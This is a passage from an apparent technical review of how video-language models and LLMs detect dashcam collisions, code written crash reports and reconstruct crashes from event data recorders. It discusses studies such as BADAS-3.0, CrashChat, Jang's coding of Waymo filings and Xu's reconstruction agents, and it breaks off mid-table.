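The fine-tuned model did much worse on the Nexar clips, which have no telemetry. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes how the clips were collected. Nexar's cameras save a recording when they sense hard braking or sudden acceleration, so even the clips of normal driving include a sudden change in speed. Annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of recordings, and the researchers released 1,500 of them: 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 clips of normal driving.

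The clips include only visible events that involved a car or truck and threatened the front of the ego vehicle. The Cruise crash would not have qualified because the car hit a pedestrian. Recall on these clips therefore does not measure how well a model finds collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, or side impacts.

The recall figures are consistent with a test set of 76 events, of which the fine-tuned model found 48. With so few events, its true recall could be between roughly 50% and 75%. Other Nexar clips made up about 5% of the model's training data, so it might do worse on clips from a completely new source.

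Molmo 2 had far higher recall, at 92.1%, but it also flagged about two-thirds of the ordinary clips, compared with about one in nine for the fine-tuned model.

Trinci and colleagues attribute the drop on Nexar to both the different source and the missing telemetry. Their results suggest that the telemetry matters more. When the model only had to separate events from normal driving, its accuracy was 90.0% on the company's own clips with telemetry, 80.9% on those clips without it, and 76.1% on Nexar.

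### What made the test easier

The pipeline cuts each six-second clip around the strongest acceleration reading, so the event almost always comes about four seconds in. Because the accelerometer data has already been used to locate the event, the model only has to classify it. An investigator with telemetry could prepare new recordings in the same way. But the pipeline considers only acceleration along the direction of travel, so a side impact might not produce the strongest reading, and the clip could then miss it.

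The cut also makes the video-only scores higher than they would be in practice. Trinci and colleagues withheld the sensor readings from the model, but they had already used those readings to choose the six seconds. Someone with only a dashcam video would first have to find the right moment, which was a major source of error for the video pipelines in the ACCIDENT challenge.

The caption scores are weaker evidence than the classifications because the teacher wrote the reference captions and the fine-tuned model had trained on thousands of captions in the same style. The fine-tuned model scored 0.44 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order, while the others scored between 0.15 and 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same family as the teacher, scored only 0.18 without the specialist programs' output.

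Mistakes can also go unnoticed. If the crash detector misclassified a pothole as a collision, the teacher model might describe a collision, and the student model would then score better on the test if it described one too. People verified the event classes in the test set, but the study reports no similar check of the captions.

The classification scores therefore deserve more weight, although they also favour the student model. It had trained on thousands of clips labelled under the same scheme, while the general models received no worked examples. Some of its advantage may come from having learned how the scheme separates near-collisions from ordinary braking. Worked examples in the prompt helped Gemini 1.5 in the 2024 test by Abu Tami and colleagues, so a fairer comparison would give the general models a few examples. It would also include the strongest models available in December 2026.

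### Training on video alone

In *VLM-AutoDrive* (March 2026), Bhat, Huang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models on crashes without giving them telemetry. They cut about 10,000 Nexar videos into some 53,000 clips of four to six seconds. About 43,000 clips showed normal driving, 9,000 a near-collision and only 1,000 a collision.

With data this uneven, a model can do well in training by hardly ever answering "collision". The first fine-tuned version identified no collisions correctly. The researchers then repeated the collision clips up to 15 times and the near-collisions twice, and added captions, questions and worked reasoning written by other language models. Some of this added text used details from Nexar's human-made records of each event, such as which side of the vehicle was hit.

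They tested two models on 198 clips, 66 from each class, so always giving the same answer would score 33.3%.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Collision recall before | Collision recall after | Near-collision recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1 7B | 35.35% | 77.27% | 0% | 54.5% | 83.3% |
| NVILA 8B | 38.89% | 86.36% | 0% | 69.6% | 92.4% |

After training, Cosmos-Reason1 still missed 30 of the 66 collisions. The published precision and recall figures imply that it labelled at least 20 of those 30 as near-collisions. NVILA missed 20 and labelled at least 15 of them as near-collisions. In most of the collisions they missed, both models recognised the danger but could not tell that the vehicles had touched. Sensor readings should help with this distinction, and Trinci and colleagues found that telemetry helped most when the model had to separate all three classes.

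The trained models were more accurate with more images, whereas extra images had made some of the untrained models less accurate. Accuracy was 40.9% for a version trained at one image per second, 65.7% at 15 and 76.3% at 30. Training therefore seems to let a model use extra images that would otherwise lower its accuracy. But 30 images per second is practical only for very short clips, so another method still has to find the relevant few seconds of video first.

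Cosmos-Reason1 was less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning before answering (63.1%) than when it answered directly (77.3%). Bhat and colleagues think this is because they had too few reasoning examples. An investigator who wants to read this model's reasoning would get less accurate answers.

CrashChat, which Liang, Li and colleagues released in December 2025, handles six tasks. It recognises crashes, finds when they begin and end, and finds when the danger first became visible. It also describes the crash, explains its cause and identifies how it could have been prevented. The researchers built it on VideoLLaMA3, a general video model with 7 billion parameters.

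Training on all six tasks together improved crash recognition but made the model worse at timing. CrashChat therefore uses two sets of adapters, one trained on all six tasks for recognition and the written answers, and the other trained only on the two timing tasks.

For crash recognition, the researchers report that the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 0.579 before training to 0.979 after. They score timing by dividing the overlap between the predicted and actual intervals by the total time the two cover. For example, if a crash lasts from second 4 to second 6 and the model predicts 4.6 to 6.6, the score is about 0.54. CrashChat averaged 0.55 and the untrained model 0.16.

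The near-perfect recognition score is hard to interpret because all 11,322 crash videos came from one collection, MM-AU, while the normal videos came from two others, Nexar and D2City. A model could get most answers right by learning to tell the collections apart, for example by length or picture quality, without recognising crashes. This shortcut would also work on the test videos, which came from the same mixture. The timing scores are more informative, because recognising the collection does not help a model identify when the crash began. In an outside test by Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, CrashChat gave a correct account of only 3.7% to 8.8% of events, depending on the prompt.

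### Whether a language model should do the detecting

A model that only sorts clips into classes does not need to produce language. Trinci and colleagues expect that a well-trained pure video model, such as one from the V-JEPA family, would probably classify events better than theirs. V-JEPA models learn about motion by predicting abstract features of the hidden parts of a video, and a small added component can turn those features into a probability of collision. Trinci and colleagues aimed to produce descriptions, so they used classification mainly to check how well their model understood a scene.

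*BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) compares the two kinds of model directly. The BADAS-3.0 model, from November 2026, is a V-JEPA-type video model with 1 billion parameters. The scores below are average precision on Nexar clips that stop 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event. Average precision summarises precision over all possible alarm thresholds. If half the clips lead to an event, random answers would score about 0.5.

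| System | Training for this task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.538 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 17,479 videos with descriptions | 0.706 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B | None | 0.694 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B, fine-tuned | 479,214 clips | 0.889 |
| BADAS-2.0 | About 2 million clips | 0.940 |
| BADAS-3.0 | 1.88 million clips | 0.949 |

The authors have a commercial interest in this result. They developed the earlier versions at Nexar, and *BADAS* (2025) calls one of those versions the "commercial variant". They now work at the company Empiric Earth and plan to release BADAS-3.0 openly. The test clips come from Nexar, as did the videos used to train the earlier versions.

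The Gemini scores reported in November come from *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026), the April report on BADAS-2.0. They are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much less capable than Gemini 4. The April report also shows that Gemini had far less training data than BADAS and had to write its risk estimate as a decimal number, because the researchers could not read its internal probabilities. They could read those of Cosmos-Reason2, another language model, and they trained it on far more clips than Gemini. It scored within 0.06 of BADAS-3.0. Much of Gemini's deficit may therefore be due to its training and the way it had to answer, though the video models still scored highest.

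The task also differs from analysing a recorded event, because BADAS has to predict a collision, whereas an investigator's model can use the impact and its aftermath. The comparison is good evidence that video models recognise danger well, but it does not measure how well either kind of model identifies a collision that has already occurred.

Where telemetry is available, an even smaller program can find crashes. In Bianconcini and colleagues' tests, ranking events by their strongest jolt alone gave an average precision of 89.6%. Two small neural networks, each with fewer than 2 million parameters, reached about 97.5% using only accelerometer data. The faster one took 7 milliseconds per event on a single processor core.

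The best network's average precision dropped to about 86% in a more realistic test, which used 735,000 harsh driving events recorded by about 123,000 vehicles over two days in February 2026. Reviewers confirmed only 143 of these events as crashes. With the threshold set to find 75% of the confirmed crashes, one network raised 10 false alarms, compared with 780 for the simple ranking. However, the reviewers had checked only the 1,000 events that the networks ranked as most suspicious, so the true recall is lower if there were other crashes further down the rankings.

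These networks do not identify near-collisions or describe what happened, so a language model is still useful after they find an event. In BADAS-Reason, a companion system from the BADAS developers, the video model picks out the most dangerous image, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B writes a sentence about the hazard and a short instruction to the driver. Goldshmidt and colleagues report that the instruction matched the reference answer exactly in 43.6% of 887 test cases, up from 12.2% before fine-tuning. Exact matching counts harmless differences in wording as errors, so the instructions were probably better than that figure suggests. But the language model receives only one image, which cannot show whether a collision followed.

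## Turning written crash reports into coded data

Researchers outside the company that runs the vehicle often have only a written report of a crash, without video or telemetry. To count crashes from such reports, they first have to code the reports, turning the free text into fixed fields, each with a short list of permitted values. Common fields are the type of crash, each vehicle's manoeuvre, the worst injury, the lighting conditions and any contributing factor, such as a driver running a red light. An analyst can then count the rear-end crashes that happened after dark without rereading every report.

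Crash reports omit details, so the coding scheme must include "unknown" as a permitted value. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also publishes estimates for some missing values in its national crash data. Its manual lists these "imputed" values for light conditions, crash type and worst injury as separate variables, so analysts can tell them from recorded values. If a language model guesses a missing value, the guess goes in the same column as the recorded values, and analysts can't tell them apart later.

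### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

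| What happened | When the company must report |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing | Within five days of learning of the crash |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle or struck something | By the 15th of the next month |
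| Important new information about a five-day crash | By the 15th of the next month |

Earlier versions required reports of all ADS crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the changes cut the paperwork from about 31,000 hours a year to 19,000. They also changed the mix of crashes in the data, which now leave out minor scrapes in which another driver hit the automated vehicle but still include those in which the automated vehicle did the hitting. An analyst who compares coded crashes from before and after June 2025 could mistake the new mix for a change in how the vehicles drive.

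The company writes the narrative, and NHTSA publishes it as submitted, apart from redactions. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a company must report even unverified allegations, so first reports can be incomplete. The company must pass on new information it receives but need not seek it out. Coding only the first version of a report can therefore miss an injury that a later version records. For example, Waymo updated its report on a September 2025 crash in Los Angeles solely to change the severity field to a minor injury, according to a copy of the filing on Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxis.

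Companies can claim that parts of the narrative are confidential business information. NHTSA also removes personal details, including the day of the month and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) lists the marks that replace missing text. The most common mark in Waymo's narratives is "[XXX]". Waymo (2025) provides some of the lost detail in its own downloads, which include the dates, locations and zip codes of its reported crashes.

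### One Waymo narrative, field by field

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a Waymo filing about a three-vehicle crash in Nashville in January 2026, at 8:37 p.m. According to Waymo, its car was heading west in a right-turn lane and slowing for a red light. An eastbound SUV was almost through the intersection when a northbound pickup ran a red light and hit the SUV's rear right side. The SUV spun into the Waymo car's lane, and its front right side hit the rear left side of the Waymo car, which had stopped.

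Waymo also filled in the fixed fields of the federal form, so its entries can serve as an answer key.

| Field | What the narrative supports | Waymo's own entry |
|---|---|---|
| ADS on at impact | Yes, with a test driver in the seat | Yes |
| Vehicle that the Waymo car touched | SUV | SUV |
| Waymo car's movement | Slowing, then stationary | Stopped |
| Place | Intersection, apparently with four arms | Intersection |
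| Airbags | Deployed, but in which vehicle is open | Other party's vehicle only |
| Worst injury | Open | No injury reported |
| Towing | Open | Waymo car not towed, other vehicle unknown |
| Weather | Open | Clear |
| Police | Open | Nashville police named |
| Light | Dark, but street lighting is open | None listed |

A model might enter "no injury" because the narrative describes the damage and mentions no injuries. That would match Waymo's entry, but the narrative doesn't support it, and the same guess would be wrong for other crashes. Even Waymo's entry means only that nobody had reported an injury.

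A model might also infer the lighting from the time of the crash. Nashville is dark at 8:37 p.m. in January, but crash databases usually distinguish lit streets from unlit ones, and the narrative doesn't mention street lamps. Reported times can also be wrong. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online register of robot incidents, reproduces an October 2026 narrative that puts a crash in Atlanta at "6:19 AM PDT". PDT is Pacific time, so it would have been 9:19 a.m. in Atlanta, in daylight. If someone at Waymo typed the wrong time zone and the crash happened at 6:19 local time, it was still dark.

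Some fields depend on a coding rule that isn't in the narrative. Crash databases often classify a crash by its "first harmful event", which in Nashville was the pickup hitting the SUV. A coder following that rule would record a crash between two vehicles going straight on crossing roads, and would enter "slowing" for the Waymo car. A coder who considers only the Waymo car's own collision would enter "stopped", as Waymo did, and would struggle to find a crash type for a spinning SUV that clips a stationary car. Both coders have read the text correctly. A careless coder might enter "turning right" because of the lane the Waymo car was in, though it never turned.

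Coders also need a rule for deciding whether the ADS was on. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 crash in New Orleans in which a test driver took over shortly before the car hit a fire hydrant. The order can cover this crash because the ADS was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, but the correct answer to whether it was on at impact is "no".

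### Frontier models against official codes

*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) tested six models on police narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas from 2015 to 2025. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the High and Instant versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. All were current in July 2026, but the three companies have since released stronger models. Each model coded six fields without being shown examples and was told to answer "unknown" unless the narrative stated or strongly supported a value.

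The table shows how often three of the models matched the official code, as a percentage. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common code.

| Field | GPT-5.5 High | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most common code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved | 97.5 | 97.3 | 58.2 | 87.1 |
| Crash type | 78.8 | 68.2 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| Intersection type | 44.3 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 80.2 |
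| Work zone | 8.8 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 97.9 |
| Road surface | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 83.9 |
| Light | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55.3 |
| All six fields | 38.5 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 76.5 |

The very low scores come mostly from models answering "unknown", not from wrong codes. The narratives average only 35 words, and all six models answered "unknown" for light conditions in 99.5% of crashes. The official database almost always has a specific code, so nearly every "unknown" counted as a disagreement. GPT-5.5 High gave a specific code for 43.2% of all values, and 88.7% of those matched the database. Claude Fable 5 gave specific codes less often, for 29.4% of values, and 94.5% of those matched.

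Whether "unknown" is the right answer depends on the field. An officer who writes nothing about roadworks probably saw none, and 97.9% of the crashes were not in a work zone. Telling the models to treat no mention as "no" would have greatly raised the work-zone scores without making the models any better at finding the 88 or so crashes that were in one. A missing mention of lighting can't be read as "no" in the same way, because every crash happens in some kind of light. The intersection scores suggest that the models also differed in how much evidence they required before choosing a specific answer. In the Nashville narrative, vehicles go straight through in both directions, which implies at least four arms. One model might count that as strong support for "four-way", while another might answer "unknown" unless the narrative used the term.

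Bharati and colleagues also wrote a simple program that searches for keywords such as "head-on" or "bicycle" and otherwise uses a default code or "unknown". It matched 57.1% of the official codes, more than any of the models. To allow for lucky matches, they calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the official codes, and always giving the most common code scores 0. GPT-5.5 High averaged 0.275 and the keyword program 0.264, while the other models scored between 0.098 and 0.266. On this evidence, a transport department would gain little by replacing keyword rules with one of these models for all six fields. The case for using a model is stronger for pedestrian and cyclist involvement, where GPT-5.5 High disagreed with the official code in 2.5% of crashes, compared with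 12.9% for always giving the same answer.

When coding crash type, GPT-5.5 High labelled 18% of crashes officially coded as angle (those in which vehicles meet at an angle) as head-on, and 9.2% of those officially coded as head-on as angle. Short narratives may not make clear which way each vehicle was heading, though nobody checked whether that explains the confusion. The model also labelled 7.5% of single-vehicle crashes as "other".

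The set-up may have limited the models' performance. The researchers used ordinary chat interfaces, uploaded each year's narratives together (about 500 on average), and ran each year's file only once. A chatbot given such a file may sort the narratives with a short program instead of reading each one, which could explain why the results were so close to those of keyword rules. Sending one narrative at a time would be a fairer test.

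### When the official code is wrong

Bharati and colleagues had no independent check of the Arkansas codes, so the number of wrong codes is unknown. They also had to match narratives to database records by date, time and road name because the two files shared no crash number. Some disagreements could therefore come from a narrative paired with the wrong crash.

If 5% of official codes are wrong and a model's errors are unrelated to them, a perfect model would score 95%, and a model that is right 95% of the time would score about 90%. But errors in the official codes can also raise a model's score. The same officer may have written the narrative and filled in the fields, so a misunderstanding can appear in both, and a model that repeats it is marked correct.

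Errors in the official codes distort a model's measured performance most for rare categories. If 1% of the crashes coded as outside a work zone actually happened in one, that would be about 41 crashes, in addition to the 88 coded correctly. A model that found all 129 would appear to have a precision of 68%, even though all 129 were correct. Such errors are a realistic concern, since Bharati and colleagues cite earlier research in which narratives revealed work-zone crashes that the official field had missed.

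The best places to look for errors in the official database are the crashes where all six models gave the same specific code and the database had a different one. There were about 71 of these for crash type and 29 for pedestrian and cyclist involvement. The models could all have made the same mistake, so someone has to read the full police report to settle each case. Bharati and colleagues propose a follow-up in which reviewers judge 400 to 600 crashes without seeing the answers.

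### Written rules for company narratives

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a model to code company crash reports. Jang examined whether automated vehicles have a different mix of crash types from human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 separate crashes from 2021 to 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from before the Fable series, received one narrative at a time with the same long instructions and had to choose from fixed values.

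The instructions address many of the errors a model could make in coding the Nashville narrative. The model must code only what the text supports, and must not enter "no injury" just because the text doesn't mention injuries. It must decide which vehicle struck the other from the parts that touched, not from who seems to be at fault. Jang also asked the model to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, a judgement the Insurance Institute's researchers made by hand. The model must answer "no" unless there is specific evidence for "yes", such as an injury, an airbag deployment or a police visit.

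A tow of the automated vehicle is not enough to show that a crash was serious. Operators often recover a vehicle that cannot continue, for example because a knock has put a sensor out of alignment. In the full set of crashes, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 and only the other party's vehicle in 159, even though the automated vehicle was usually the one that had been hit. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, the share of crashes that involved reversing seemed to be 10.3 times as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes qualified as serious.

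The model must also quote the shortest passage that determines its answer about whether the crash was reportable. For the Nashville crash, that would be the clause in which Waymo gives "airbag deployment" as its reason for filing. The statement that all three vehicles sustained damage would not count, because Jang treats such sentences as boilerplate. A reviewer can check an answer against its quotation in seconds, although the quotation cannot show what the company left out of the report.

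Jang scored the model's answers against fields that companies had filled in and the model did not receive. Jang could score each field on only some of the reports.

| Field | Reports scored (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On a public road | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Worst injury | 23.5 | 97.9 |
| Towed because of damage | 24.8 | 95.6 |
| Airbag deployed | 39.6 | 95.3 |
| ADS on at impact | 98.2 | 93.3 |
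| Which vehicle struck the other | 60.5 | 86.7 |
| Light | 39.6 | 85.6 |
| Automated vehicle's movement | 97.4 | 83.0 |
| Crash type | 63.5 | 74.4 |

Companies' entries can also conflict with their narratives. Platform Aeronaut lists one January 2026 crash under San Francisco, but Waymo's narrative puts it in Daly City.

The model scored 86.7% on which vehicle struck the other, but it did poorly when the automated vehicle was the one that struck. The companies' contact fields showed this in 26 crashes, and the model agreed in only seven. Jang thinks that it followed the companies' wording despite the instruction to consider only the contact. A September 2026 narrative from Los Angeles, which The Machine Record reproduces, shows how that could happen. Waymo wrote that the front of an SUV "made contact with" the front of its car, which was slowing but had not stopped. If the sentence swapped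 the two vehicles, it would describe the same contact but suggest that Waymo's car struck the SUV. Jang therefore used the contact fields rather than the model's answers to estimate how rarely automated vehicles run into the back of others.

Jang also edited 50 narratives to test whether the model followed the rules on reportability. When an edit added real evidence, such as an injury, the model raised its answer in 94% to 100% of cases. When an edit should have made no difference, the answer changed in about 18% of cases. Adding a tow of the automated vehicle changed it in 15%, despite the explicit rule, and renaming the company changed it in 14%. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs, but the model clearly did not always follow the written rules.

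More of the model's errors came from facts missing from the narratives than from facts it misread. Companies named a police agency in the report fields for 512 crashes, and the model judged 240 of these not reportable. In 237 of the 240, the narrative contained nothing about the police. The same information is missing from the narrative in the Nashville report.

Jang checked the model against human coders only by comparing its totals with those published by the Insurance Institute. The model marked 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, and the institute's researchers marked 21.6% of a similar set. Because Jang did not compare results crash by crash, the model and the researchers could still have disagreed about many individual crashes despite the similar totals.

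The study mainly found that automated vehicles had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and relatively few crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The model found all 59 single-vehicle crashes that Jang could check, but only 84.3% of the crashes it labelled single-vehicle were correctly labelled. Correcting for the wrong labels lowers the ratio to between 0.16 and 0.48, so the errors had made the difference look smaller than it was. The turning result is less certain because the fields that companies fill in do not record enough to check the model's answers.

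### One party's account

Even a coder who makes no mistakes records only the company's version of events. Early on 26 July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, then crossed the road and hit a Waymo car. Waymo's report, as summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, lists three injured people: the pedestrian and two Waymo passengers. Police told reporters that one person had gone to hospital and four others had complained of pain, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Pico-Union leaves 1 hospitalized* (2026). The two extra people may have been in the other car, but a coder working only from Waymo's report would not know about them.

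News coverage is not always an independent check either. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) gives the same sequence of events as Waymo's report and attributes that account to the company.

Cruise's first two reports on its October 2023 crash did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. A model could have coded every field of both reports correctly, with a supporting quotation for each, and the dragging would still have been missing from the database.

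NHTSA uses the reports to find crashes that need a closer look. On 23 January 2026, Waymo told the agency that one of its cars had hit a child near an elementary school that day, and it filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation, in which it can demand evidence beyond the company's narrative.

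## From what happened to why: reconstruction, cause and fault

An investigator has to establish the order of events, the cause, and who was at fault, which are separate questions. A fluent report can blur the distinction between them. For example, "The driver accelerated and caused the crash" gives an order of events and a cause, but most readers will also take it to mean that the driver was at fault.

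News coverage of a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 did not separate reconstruction, cause and fault. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The car had Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is a driver-assistance system rather than an automated driving system (ADS) because a person has to supervise it. The driver told police that the software was on, according to Fortune (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, then examined data from the car. Its preliminary findings, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), were that the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

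Those findings describe an order of events. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* goes further in its summary, attributing to the NTSB the conclusion that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash. But the agency had published only preliminary facts, and in a notice about an earlier Tesla crash it had warned readers not to draw conclusions about cause from a preliminary report (NTSB, 2021).

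Fault is also unresolved. The data record how far down the pedal was, but not why. The Next Web also reports that the driver told police he had passed out. A deliberate press, a mistake and a loss of consciousness could all leave the same pedal reading, but a court might treat them very differently. The victim's family has sued both Tesla and the driver, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026).

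### Testing a causal claim

The usual test of a cause is to ask whether the crash would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car. The distance the car needs to stop is:

Stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The table assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

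| Speed | Reaction time | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 1.5 seconds | 33 m | 43 m |
| 20 mph | 1.5 seconds | 19 m | 23 m |
| 30 mph | 0.5 seconds | 20 m | 29 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph on a dry road hits a pedestrian after its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car would have stopped in time at 20 mph, or at 30 mph with a faster reaction. Both the speed and the slow reaction are therefore causes under the counterfactual test, which does not rank them. On a wet road, only the lower speed would have prevented the crash.

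A video of this crash could show the car's speed and when it began to brake, but not the car stopping from 20 mph, because that never happened. The investigator has to work out that outcome from physics, a simulation or similar events, and the answer depends on assumptions such as tyre grip. The test also has a well-known flaw. If either of two failures would have caused the crash on its own, removing just one would not have prevented it, so the test wrongly rules out both as causes.

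Researchers have begun to build these questions into tests of models. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which tests driving models, separates the road users and objects that affect the ego vehicle's behaviour from those that are merely prominent. It also includes questions about what would change if the scene were different. *CCTVBench* (2026) pairs traffic-camera videos with edited versions that lack the critical event. Some models answered "yes" to the same question about both versions, so their answer did not depend on the event. Others missed the event in the original and based their answers about its cause on that mistake.

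### What logs can show

Television footage of the Katy crash shows the car crossing a lawn at speed and ramming the front room, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The footage cannot show whether the software or the driver's foot was accelerating the car. Tesla's head of AI wrote on X within days that the driver had pressed the pedal to 100% and reached 73 mph. The NTSB's findings later matched that account, but for about three weeks the public had no independent confirmation of it.

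A correct statement that automation was engaged can still mislead. As in the New Orleans hydrant crash, a field that records only whether the system was on in the last 30 seconds would hide the driver's override in Katy. An analyst could then count the Katy crash as evidence against the software.

TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two crashes from October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped on a freeway and another vehicle hit it. Redacted federal reports suggest that driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of each impact, but they do not establish whether the system stopped the car, the driver did, or something broke. Finding out would require a log of each braking command, its source and the time the driver took over. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026)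 also raised the problem of how little the public can learn from redacted records.

### Reconstructing the seconds before a crash

Most cars now carry an event data recorder (EDR), which saves about 5 to 10 seconds of speed, pedal and steering data when it senses an impact. One crash can trigger several recordings, so an investigator has to work out which recording belongs to which collision. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis*, used language models for this task. They studied 277 US rear-end crashes in which the car in front was slowing down, which the study dates to 2017 to 2022. The crashes came from a federal database of field investigations and were not selected for involving automated vehicles.

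The system divides the work between two agents, which are language models with separate instructions. The first, Claude 3.7, receives a text description of the crash and the investigators' scene diagram, and writes an account of the collisions in order. If the diagram and the text conflict, it must follow the text. The second agent receives that account and the EDR data. It identifies the striking car and the struck car, and selects the recording from each that best matches the first collision. Xu and colleagues tried three models in this role: DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

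The second agent's instructions contain five rules, which the researchers call reasoning anchors:

1. Read the first agent's account before looking at the EDR data.
2. Discard recordings that are empty or unrelated to the crash.
3. If a car has no usable recording, write "No Record" and rely on the other evidence.
4. Do not assume that time zero in a recording is the exact moment of impact.
5. If several recordings overlap, choose the one that best fits the moments before the first collision.

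Xu and colleagues report 100% accuracy over 4,155 trials, which were 15 runs of each of the 277 crashes. In 238 of those crashes, every collision had exactly one recording, so there was little to decide. Only the other 39 were a real test, and getting all of them right is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7% on similar crashes.

The models also had less to reconstruct than the title suggests. Crash investigators had already coded who hit whom, and the text given to the first agent included lines such as "Contact between Vehicle 2's back and Vehicle 3's front". The researchers scored only the choice of cars and recordings, not the written accounts or the reasons the models gave.

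Two researchers who studied the same 39 crashes were right in 72 of 78 judgements, or 92.3%. They had experience in traffic safety but no training in crash reconstruction, so the comparison does not show that the system matches a specialist. They also set the reference answers themselves, by reviewing their disagreements after another language model, GPT-o1, flagged possible conflicts. A mistake they shared with the system would therefore count as correct. The system took 23 to 44 seconds per crash, compared with about six and a half minutes for a person.

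One of the 39 crashes had conflicting records. A Honda ran into the back of a Toyota, which spun into an oncoming Hyundai. The database marked one of the Toyota's six recordings as unrelated, two as belonging to the first collision and three to the second. One of the two marked as the first collision shows the Toyota slowing smoothly from 24 to 3 km/h. The other is identical to the recordings of the second collision and shows the car slowing to 2 km/h, then jumping to 31 km/h with the steering swinging and the accelerator at 100%.

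Xu and colleagues concluded that the second of these was probably mislabelled. An investigator who trusted the label could decide that the Toyota's driver had floored the accelerator before the Honda hit, and then look for a cause in the wrong car. All three models chose the right recording every time when given the five rules, but Gemini 2.5 Pro chose wrongly in all ten attempts without them.

Removing the rules lowered accuracy across the 39 crashes from 99.7% to 96.5%. Accuracy with the rules was below 100% because DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini each made two errors on one crash, although the same instructions had produced no errors in the main test. The rules helped with conflicting records, but Xu and colleagues wrote them for rear-end crashes and have not tested them on other types.

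### Describing a crash and explaining it

*CrashSight* (Gan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses only roadside-camera video as evidence. The test contains 250 clips and about 13,000 multiple-choice questions, including reworded versions. Three categories of question cover the scene, the parties involved and the aftermath. Three others cover the mechanics of the crash, the order of events and fault. A seventh tests whether a model can identify questions that cannot be answered from the video, such as whether a driver had been drinking.

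The scores mostly do not support the abstract's claim that models describe scenes well but struggle with temporal and causal reasoning. In the table, "describing" and "explaining" are each the simple average of the scores in three categories, in percent.

| Model | Describing | Explaining | Parties involved | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 47.8 | 46.6 | 36.0 | 50.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 61.6 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 58.6 |
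| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 60.1 | 56.9 | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.6 | 62.9 | 51.9 | 66.7 |
| InternVL3 2B | 65.0 | 70.1 | 52.1 | 70.1 |
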